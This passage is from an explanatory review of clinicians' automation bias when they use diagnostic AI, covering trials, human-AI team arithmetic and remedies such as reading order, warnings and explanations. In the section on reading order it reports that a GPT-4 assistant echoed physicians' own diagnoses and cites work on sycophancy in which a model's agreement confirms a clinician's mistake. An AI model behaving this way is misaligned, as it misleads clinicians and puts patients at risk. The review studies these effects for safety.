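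The errors were also much more common than in a working system. The advice was wrong for 14% of the eardrum photographs, a quarter of the chest X-rays and 30% of the mammograms in the main test. In the residents' study it was wrong half the time. As in a validation test, errors this frequent may make participants more careful than they would be at work, but many followed the wrong advice anyway.

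Doctors judging written cases lack much of what they would normally use to catch a mistake. They cannot examine the patient, ask another question or wait to see whether a fever goes down. The physicians who judged the invented drug saw only a label and a list of recoveries. In a hospital they would also have known the patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease, any of which might have exposed the false classification. Their mistakes also had no consequences, as in other simulations.

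The most useful figures for harm relative to having no AI come from the experiments with unaided readings, such as the 17 points lost on eardrums and the 32 points on missed breast cancers. The 14-point difference in the Qazi trial and the drop of up to 60 points in the mammography experiment measure how much better clinicians do when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Those figures could help a hospital that already uses an AI estimate the effect of an error, but they could not help a hospital decide whether to introduce an AI.

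## Trials of clinicians working with real AI output

A hospital deciding whether to introduce an AI needs to know its net effect, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and what clinicians do when it is. Researchers can measure this by giving clinicians a working model's output, including any errors it makes. Some studies use old cases with known answers, and others are randomised trials with patients. Most studies record only the final decision, so they are better at showing whether an AI helps than when clinicians anchor on it.

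### Reader studies

In a reader study, a group of clinicians judges the same past cases with and without the AI, usually weeks apart so that they forget the images. The researchers need many clinicians as well as many cases, because an AI can help one radiologist and hinder another.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study of radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI. With the AI, their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, and their reading time was about the same.

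As in the earlier example of radiologists who found 85 cancers instead of 80, these averages can hide cases where the AI led a radiologist to a worse answer. To find those cases, researchers have to compare each radiologist's readings of the same image with and without the AI, and allow for answers that would have changed on a second reading even without it.

Reader studies also usually include a much higher proportion of patients with disease than clinics do, so a working model's errors appear too often, just as planted errors do. If half of the mammograms show cancer and the software calls one in ten of those cancers benign, a radiologist gets a false benign result on one mammogram in 20, compared with one in 2,000 in the earlier example.

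### Doctors with a language model

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

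The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

The 92% for GPT-4 alone came from prompts that the researchers had refined and that included the whole case. A physician who typed a short question may never have seen such a good answer, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group used chatbots less than once a month, if at all. The result therefore doesn't show that the physicians rejected a lot of good advice. The 92% is also imprecise, because it comes from three attempts at six cases.

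In a later trial, reported in *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American generalists to write treatment plans for cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than without it, but still below many AI systems working alone. The chat records show that they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

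Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included those suggestions, they would have done better than they actually did and better than the AI. That is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because the physicians would have had to recognise the valuable suggestions without the graders' answer key. Some physicians may also have left out steps they considered too obvious to write down.

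The AI systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. A doctor who carefully checks everything on the screen can still miss an omission, because she has to notice what the AI left out.

A smaller trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, also compared assisted physicians with the AI alone. The physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times the AI's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the physicians could have done much worse or much better than the AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that these clinicians did not always beat the AI alone. They describe the evidence as highly uncertain.

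### Testing the team against its better member

Whether a clinician does better with the AI than without it is a fairly weak test. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, someone working with a more accurate AI can pass by always following its advice, which raises the question of why a person is involved. A stronger test is whether the clinician and the AI together do better than either does alone.

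Suppose a clinician and an AI each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases independently:

| Clinician alone | AI alone | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 700 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 |

The clinician is right in 750 cases and the AI in 850. Now suppose that she sees the AI's answers and keeps her own whenever they agree. The result depends on what she does in the 200 cases where they disagree:

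| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Cases corrected | Cases made worse | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 90 | 30 | 810 |
| 70% | 40% | 105 | 20 | 835 |
| 90% | 50% | 135 | 25 | 860 |

In the first row she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The team's accuracy is then a weighted average of hers and the AI's, so it cannot exceed the better of the two, however much she relies on the AI. To beat the AI, she has to reject more wrong advice than right advice. In the first row she rejects wrong advice 20 times and right advice 60 times. In the last row she rejects wrong advice 25 times and right advice 15 times.

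If a team fails the test, the clinician is therefore accepting too much wrong advice, rejecting too much right advice, or both. She may still have some ability to tell good advice from bad, as she clearly does in the second row, where the team falls short of the AI. A team can also pass despite automation bias, as in the last row, where the clinician follows half of the wrong advice that contradicts her.

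In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derived general conditions under which a human-AI team outperforms either member alone, based on how well each corrects the other's errors. They also analysed seven clinical studies and found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI can discourage people from correcting it.

A very accurate AI also makes the test harder to pass, for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose an update raises the AI's score to 930, so that only the AI is right in 190 cases and only the clinician is right in 10. Even if she catches all 10 of those errors, the team beats the AI only if she rejects its correct advice in at most 9 of the 190 cases. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that she anchored.

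These counts work only if the final answer is either the clinician's or the AI's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are more than two options, the team may choose one that neither proposed at first. When a chatbot gives a list of diagnoses, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of the final answers directly.

### What the pooled analyses found

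A recent analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. The seven points are a rough guide at best, because the article is a doctor's opinion column and does not explain how the analysts measured performance. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* similarly describes what appears to be the same analysis, by Liu and colleagues, but without the two figures. It adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case to the other.

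"Fewer than half" may make the teams look worse than they were, because a team has to beat whichever member happened to score higher. If a clinician and an AI both have a true accuracy of 80%, and each judges 100 cases with independent errors, the higher of their two measured scores will average about 82%. A team with a true accuracy of 82% would fail to beat that higher score about half the time.

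The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams usually did worse than the AI when the AI was the better member, but beat both members when the human was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging advice about it.

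*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. That criticism may be fair, but radiologists also get little chance to learn this in practice, since they find out about missed cancers late or not at all.

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, an analysis of 12 studies, found that clinicians at every level of training improved with AI. Non-specialists such as primary care doctors improved most, and dermatologists least. The non-specialists had more room to improve, so their larger gains do not show that they were better at deciding which advice to follow.

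*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The earlier figure of 5 cancers per 1,000 women came from MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the trial's final results. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is normal in Sweden.

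For the other half, the AI gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. Using the AI this way reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
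| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 82 with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim.

This is good evidence that the AI-supported programme found more cancers with less work, but weaker evidence that women will live longer. Sensitivity rose mostly because radiologists found about 75 more cancers at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

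The results also do not show how the AI's marks and scores affected the radiologists' judgement, because the AI changed the number of readers too. The radiologists could have found the extra cancers because of the marks, the extra attention to examinations that scored 10, or both.

Anchoring would be most dangerous in women who have cancer but a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes a retrospective study of what appears to be the same software. The version used in MASAI scored about 13% of the cancers found at screening and 55% of the interval cancers below 10. At the detection rate without AI, that 13% is about one in 1,550 women screened, close to the earlier illustration of one in 2,000. However, a score of 9 is less reassuring than a "benign" label.

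In MASAI, a single radiologist would have read such a mammogram. If she missed the cancer, the score may have influenced her, and a second radiologist might have caught it. The interval cancer rate is reassuring about the combined risk from the score's influence and from single reading, but it does not measure either one separately.

In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as an independent third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's score was high enough, the case was discussed at a meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI's results could still influence that discussion, but they could not falsely reassure either radiologist during the first reading. The drawback is that each mammogram still needs two radiologists to read it.

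### Colonoscopy

In colonoscopy, the AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the AI raised the share from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

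This measure can also miss omission errors. If the AI marks one adenoma and the doctor overlooks a second because the AI did not mark it, the patient still counts as a success.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor, to work with or without the AI. The AI read the clinicians' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem.

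A panel of family physicians graded 2,000 of the notes. With AI, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan 1.71 times. The AI also pointed out gaps in the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better decisions by the officers. Antibiotic use for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not clearly improve.

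Treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms, occurred within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Adjustment was sensible because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

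The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. A clinical officer described a baby with a cold whose raised heart rate triggered a yellow signal. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Finding the defect could matter a great deal to the child without affecting whether his cold cleared up within 14 days.

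The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how officers responded to them. It rated 918 of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At least 634 of the 716 must have involved advice that the panel had rated as safe and appropriate, so the main problem with red alerts seems to have been underreliance.

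Green signals could have had the opposite effect, because an officer who has missed something and then sees green has less reason to think again. The review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often green signals were wrong or whether they stopped officers from reconsidering.

### Recording the first judgement

Researchers cannot tell from outcomes how often clinicians anchored, because outcomes don't show what the clinicians would have decided without the AI. The Kenyan officers had begun their notes before the AI commented, so a researcher could compare the earlier and later versions. In MASAI, the AI scored examinations before any radiologist read them, so there was no earlier reading to compare.

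A screening trial could fill this gap by hiding the AI's score and marks for a random half of examinations until the radiologist had recorded a first reading, with the same number of readers in both halves. Comparing these first readings with those made while the AI's output was visible would show how low scores affected cancer detection.

Such a trial would be large but feasible. Based on MASAI's rates without AI and the retrospective study of its software, about 1.6 women per 1,000 would have a cancer that scored below 10, and radiologists without AI would find roughly 40% of those cancers at screening. If seeing the low scores cut that share to 20%, researchers would need about 82 such cancers in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. They would have to enroll about 100,000 women in total, roughly as many as MASAI did. A smaller effect would require many more.

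## Experiments on ways to reduce anchoring

Hiding the AI's output until radiologists have recorded their own reading would help researchers measure anchoring, and might also reduce it. Designers can also add warnings or explanations, or have the AI criticise the clinician's plan. Most of these remedies take extra time or lead clinicians to ignore some good advice, so a fair test should include both cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

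### The order of reading

A radiologist who records her reading of an image before seeing the AI's label forms her first opinion from the image alone. She can then compare her answer with the AI's, which should make a disagreement harder to overlook.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six of the written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. One group of 27 saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first with their usual resources, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them. The researchers had instructed the AI, a version of GPT-4, to analyse each case independently, list where it and the physician disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

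The average score was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. The AI-second group's first answers, given using usual resources, served as the comparison and averaged 75%. The 3-point gap between AI first and AI second could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

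Order seemed to matter more for "clinically actionable decisions", meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That interval is probably too narrow, because the test treats each case as independent although each physician completed about four. In the AI-second group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's advice and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 fell by only one point out of four.

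AI-second reading took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), though this difference could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

The AI-second group may have done worse partly because the AI anchored on the physicians' answers, even though the researchers had told it to complete its own analysis before considering theirs. In a sample of 58 instances, the AI's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answers, and 3% of the time when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample came from only two of the six cases, but the difference for diagnoses was large.

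A physician who sees such a list may take it for a second opinion when it partly repeats her own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how this could become a loop, in which a clinician's mistaken diagnosis steers the model to a wrong answer, and the model's confidence then seems to confirm the mistake. In principle, the software can avoid this simply by running the model on the case alone and storing the result before the physician enters her answer. This form of AI-second reading might do better than the version Everett and colleagues tested.

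### Why good advice favours AI-first reading

The trial cannot show which order is safer when the AI is wrong, because the AI's advice was usually good. The AI scored close to 90% alone, and the researchers added no deliberate errors. Suppose that seeing the AI's advice first, rather than second, raises accuracy by 4 points on cases where the AI is right and lowers it by 20 points on cases where it is wrong. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, AI-first reading gains 3.6 points and loses 2, so overall accuracy rises. If the AI is right in 75% of cases, it gains 3 points and loses 5, so overall accuracy falls. AI-first reading could therefore do better in a trial with a very accurate AI even if it made the AI's errors much more dangerous.

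There is a reasonable argument for showing advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. If physicians resist advice once they have committed to an answer, showing it only then will keep them from following some right advice as well as some wrong advice.

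### Judging first when the AI is wrong

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to deliberately wrong AI advice when they see it before or after making their own judgement. In the first experiment, 150 members of the public read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A made-up AI gave the right rating for the first two crimes and the wrong one for the last. About half of the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the rest gave theirs first.

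On the last crime, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The people who judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them were right at that step, compared with 34% of the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Few people adopted the AI's verdict. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 chose "medium". Some of the 32 had probably chosen "medium" from the start, and the others had moved partway toward the AI's verdict, like the radiologist who settled on category 3. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine crimes, gave a similar result. After seeing the AI's advice, about 30% of each group were right on all three crimes where the AI was wrong.

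The newest clinical test, from November 2026, was even less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) played 40 heart recordings to 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, who classified each as normal or abnormal. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but made it correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer.

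Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who saw the AI's answer first were right 64.6% of the time, and those who judged first were right 52.1% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so the groups followed the wrong advice 35% and 48% of the time, respectively. With 24 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it suggests that a large benefit is unlikely in those conditions.

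The participants who judged first also lost confidence in their first readings as the AI got worse, although those readings stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. But the total failure in the last block was an extreme test, and the researchers had paired each sound with a picture from another recording, which may have confused people.

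Some earlier experiments had better results when people made a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who chose first followed wrong AI advice less often, though they still followed some of it. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made predictions both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were the most accurate.

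These experiments suggest that an independent first reading is worth recording, but that clinicians may still abandon it. The recorded reading is more useful if the hospital acts on it. For example, if a radiologist changes a suspicious reading to a benign one after seeing the AI's label, the software could send the mammogram to another radiologist who has not seen the label. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that a third party settle disagreements between the person and the AI. Getting a second reading only when the first one changes would cost much less than getting one for every mammogram, because most readings would not change.

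### Forced reflection

Clicking "normal" takes a second and may involve little thought. Forced reflection requires the clinician to do more before seeing the AI's answer, such as waiting, listing alternatives or writing down reasons. In theory, a clinician who has looked for evidence against her own diagnosis will be better prepared to judge the AI's.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-second physicians had to propose three diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, before seeing the AI's advice. Even so, their actionable decisions were worse after they saw the advice in 8% of cases. Participants in the heart study only had to choose a category and rate their confidence, so their poor results do not rule out a benefit from deeper reflection. A trial could separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of answering first by having everyone answer before seeing the advice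 and asking only half for their reasons.

Reflection before seeing the AI's answer also does not control how clinicians respond to that answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then saw the AI's output. When they changed the category, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Reading the image first does not help a resident who then becomes more confident without looking at it again.

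The more time an AI saves clinicians, the more time they stand to lose if they have to judge each case before seeing its output. The Danish ophthalmologists hurried through photographs that the software had coloured green, so they would presumably lose most of that saving if they had to judge every photograph first.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make clinicians less willing to change it. In the experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists answered first and rarely switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong. A hospital that introduces forced reflection should therefore track how often clinicians reject good advice, as well as how often they accept bad advice.

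### Warnings and traffic lights

A confidence signal for each recommendation could help a doctor decide which ones to check, provided that the signal is lower when the AI is wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help with that decision.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June 2026, had 72 physicians with AI training diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw a general cue, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a specific cue, a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

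To set the light, the researchers prompted three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in the recommendation, and averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. A single low rating could therefore change the colour. For example, with a benchmark of 85% and ratings of 100%, 100% and 40%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red.

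Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain, about half the 14-point loss from flawed advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, though that trial used an older model. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be small.

The trial cannot show which cue helped, because it had only two groups. The traffic light seems more likely, since it showed physicians which advice to doubt, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case. A high benchmark could even increase overreliance, as Schlicker and colleagues suspect their 96% benchmark did. A trial with four groups, shown neither cue, only the traffic light, only the benchmark, or both, could separate the effects.

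The light reminded physicians to be careful, but it also gave them the combined opinion of three AI models on whether the advice was sound. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better information rather than from less automation bias. How well the method works elsewhere will depend on whether the models can spot the errors.

The three models may make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is fully confident in 20% of wrong recommendations. The light will be green for 0.8% of wrong recommendations if the models' mistakes are independent, but for 20% if they always make the same mistakes. A physician who has learned to check red recommendations may well check green ones less than she would have without a light, so these shared errors could become more dangerous.

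The trial probably understates this problem. People had inserted the errors in the advice, and a model may detect such errors more easily than ones it would have made itself. In real use, GPT-5.1 would be rating ChatGPT-5.1's own mistakes. Researchers could test this by using the model's real errors and reporting how often each colour accompanied them.

Red warning lights would also be less reliable if errors were rarer than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were flawed. Suppose a light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, 90% of the red lights are correct. If 2% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 18 correct red lights and 98 false alarms, so only about one in six red lights is correct. Physicians would then have good reason to start ignoring them.

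### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let a clinician check the AI's reasoning instead of just accepting or rejecting its answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in 2026) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Everyone judged 12 photographs of skin. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a plain-language explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images.

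The members of the public had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs. The table shows the change in the participants' accuracy in percentage points.

| What they saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
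| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations still led to the best overall result because the AI was usually right. From these figures, they would beat an answer without an explanation as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. This threshold counts all mistakes equally, which is hard to defend when one possible mistake is telling someone with melanoma that the mole is harmless.

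The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 percentage points. The plain answer helped most and the language model's explanation least, although the 8-point gap could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any type of explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to it.

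This conclusion seems too strong, because physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A wrong suggestion could replace one wrong diagnosis with another without affecting the score. To show resilience, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. That is plausible, but it fits poorly with how rarely these physicians had the right diagnosis in mind.

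The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but the physicians' first choice was right in only about a third. They were right much more often when any of their three listed diagnoses counted, so many may have listed the AI's answer second or third.

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of reading, which made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. Seeing the AI first did seem to produce more "deferential" participants, defined as those who were right only when the AI was right. Their share rose by 19 percentage points among physicians who saw the language model's explanations, but with eight groups of about 19 physicians each, that is roughly four people. The definition is also unreliable for such a hard task, because a physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two photographs would get both wrong 78%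 of the time without any influence from the AI.

### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues tested different kinds of written advice on 101 American radiologists. They gave them 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

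Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points compared with a single diagnosis. The list raised it by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes.

The figures only partly support this. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a single diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have made them no better at rejecting wrong advice, though they followed right advice somewhat more often. The AI was also right on 16 of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, which may explain some of the benefit. An analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right still favoured the reasoning, but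 the reasoning had no clear advantage on cases where the three outputs were all right or all wrong.

The most worrying result was for the list, where radiologists chose the top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The size of the difference between the three formats is uncertain, because they were wrong on different cases and the list's mistakes may have been more plausible. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a list protects doctors from anchoring better than a single answer does, which the FDA seemed to assume in its older approach to decision support.

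These two studies make it hard to give one recommendation about explanations. The skin study suggests that fluent explanations make inexperienced people defer more to the AI, while the radiology study suggests that detailed reasoning can help specialists without having that effect. A manufacturer should test its own explanations with its own users, and the tests should include wrong answers with the explanations the model would give for them.

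### AI that criticises the clinician's plan

With a critiquing system, the clinician proposes a diagnosis or plan first, and the system then points out problems. Researchers built such systems as early as the 1980s. This approach should reduce anchoring on the AI because the clinician thinks about the case first, and the AI's comments direct her attention to particular evidence. Zewe's article describes a similar idea from the skin study, in which users give a hypothesis first and the AI suggests other conditions to consider.

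Everett and colleagues' AI did this when it compared the two analyses. They point out that Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases, and attribute the larger gains in their own trial to the collaborative design. That may be right, but physicians had also become more familiar with such tools. About a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The later trial had no group with an ordinary chatbot, and both of its AI groups could see the criticism, so it cannot show how much the criticism added.

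The model is also useful as a critic only if it will disagree with the physician. If it tends to repeat the physician's diagnoses, its criticism may focus on details and miss the main mistake. Storing the model's own analysis first would help here too. The software also has to deliver the criticism, but it left out the joint analysis in 10% of the AI-second cases.

An AI that comments only on serious problems may take little extra time to use, since many plans will need no comment. But clinicians can disregard its comments, and the Kenyan clinical officers often disregarded all or part of a valid red alert. If the AI misses a mistake, its silence could also reassure the clinician who made it.

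### Showing the AI only on some cases

Selective display hides the AI's output when it is more likely to mislead than to help. The simplest rule is to hide answers in which the AI has low confidence. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and 6 of those errors are among the 20 cases in which it is least confident. Hiding its answers in those 20 cases reduces the errors that clinicians see from 10 to 4, but it also hides 14 correct answers.

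The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues gives some support for hiding the AI's low-confidence answers rather than labelling them. Seeing the AI's low-confidence errors made people much less accurate than working alone, and telling them that its confidence was low helped very little. But this result covers only the AI's errors, and hiding all low-confidence answers would also have removed the correct ones.

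Hiding the weak answers could also make clinicians more likely to follow the errors that remain. In the example, the share of visible answers that are wrong falls from 10% to 5%, which gives clinicians less reason to check, and the remaining errors are the ones in which the AI is most confident. Suppose a clinician followed 40% of the errors when all answers were visible, or four of the original ten. At the same rate, she would follow 1.6 of the remaining four. If she became twice as likely to follow them, she would follow 3.2, and two-thirds of the expected reduction would be lost.

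Another rule is to show the AI's answer only when it disagrees with the clinician's recorded one. This saves time and avoids reassuring a clinician when both are wrong. It does not protect a clinician from changing a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Clinicians would also soon learn that an empty screen means the AI agrees, which would reassure them anyway unless the software sometimes withheld disagreements too.

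### Training

Training could teach clinicians when an AI is likely to fail, how to check it and what automation bias feels like in practice. The evidence so far for general courses is discouraging. In the first Pakistani trial, flawed advice still lowered the scores of physicians who had completed AI training, though they might have done even worse without the training. Everett and colleagues found an 8% rate of worse decisions even though they had reminded participants that the AI could make mistakes and encouraged them to challenge it.

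*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that AI may help physicians more when they are also trained in AI, or when the software is part of a collaborative workflow. But training that helps physicians use good advice may not help them reject bad advice, so researchers should report its effects on each separately.

Practice at the medical task itself may help more. In the skin study, the members of the public who deferred to the AI had been right 65.8% of the time without it, compared with 72.5% for the others. People who are better at a task probably need to defer less and are more able to catch errors, but this comparison does not show that teaching people the task would change how they respond to AI.

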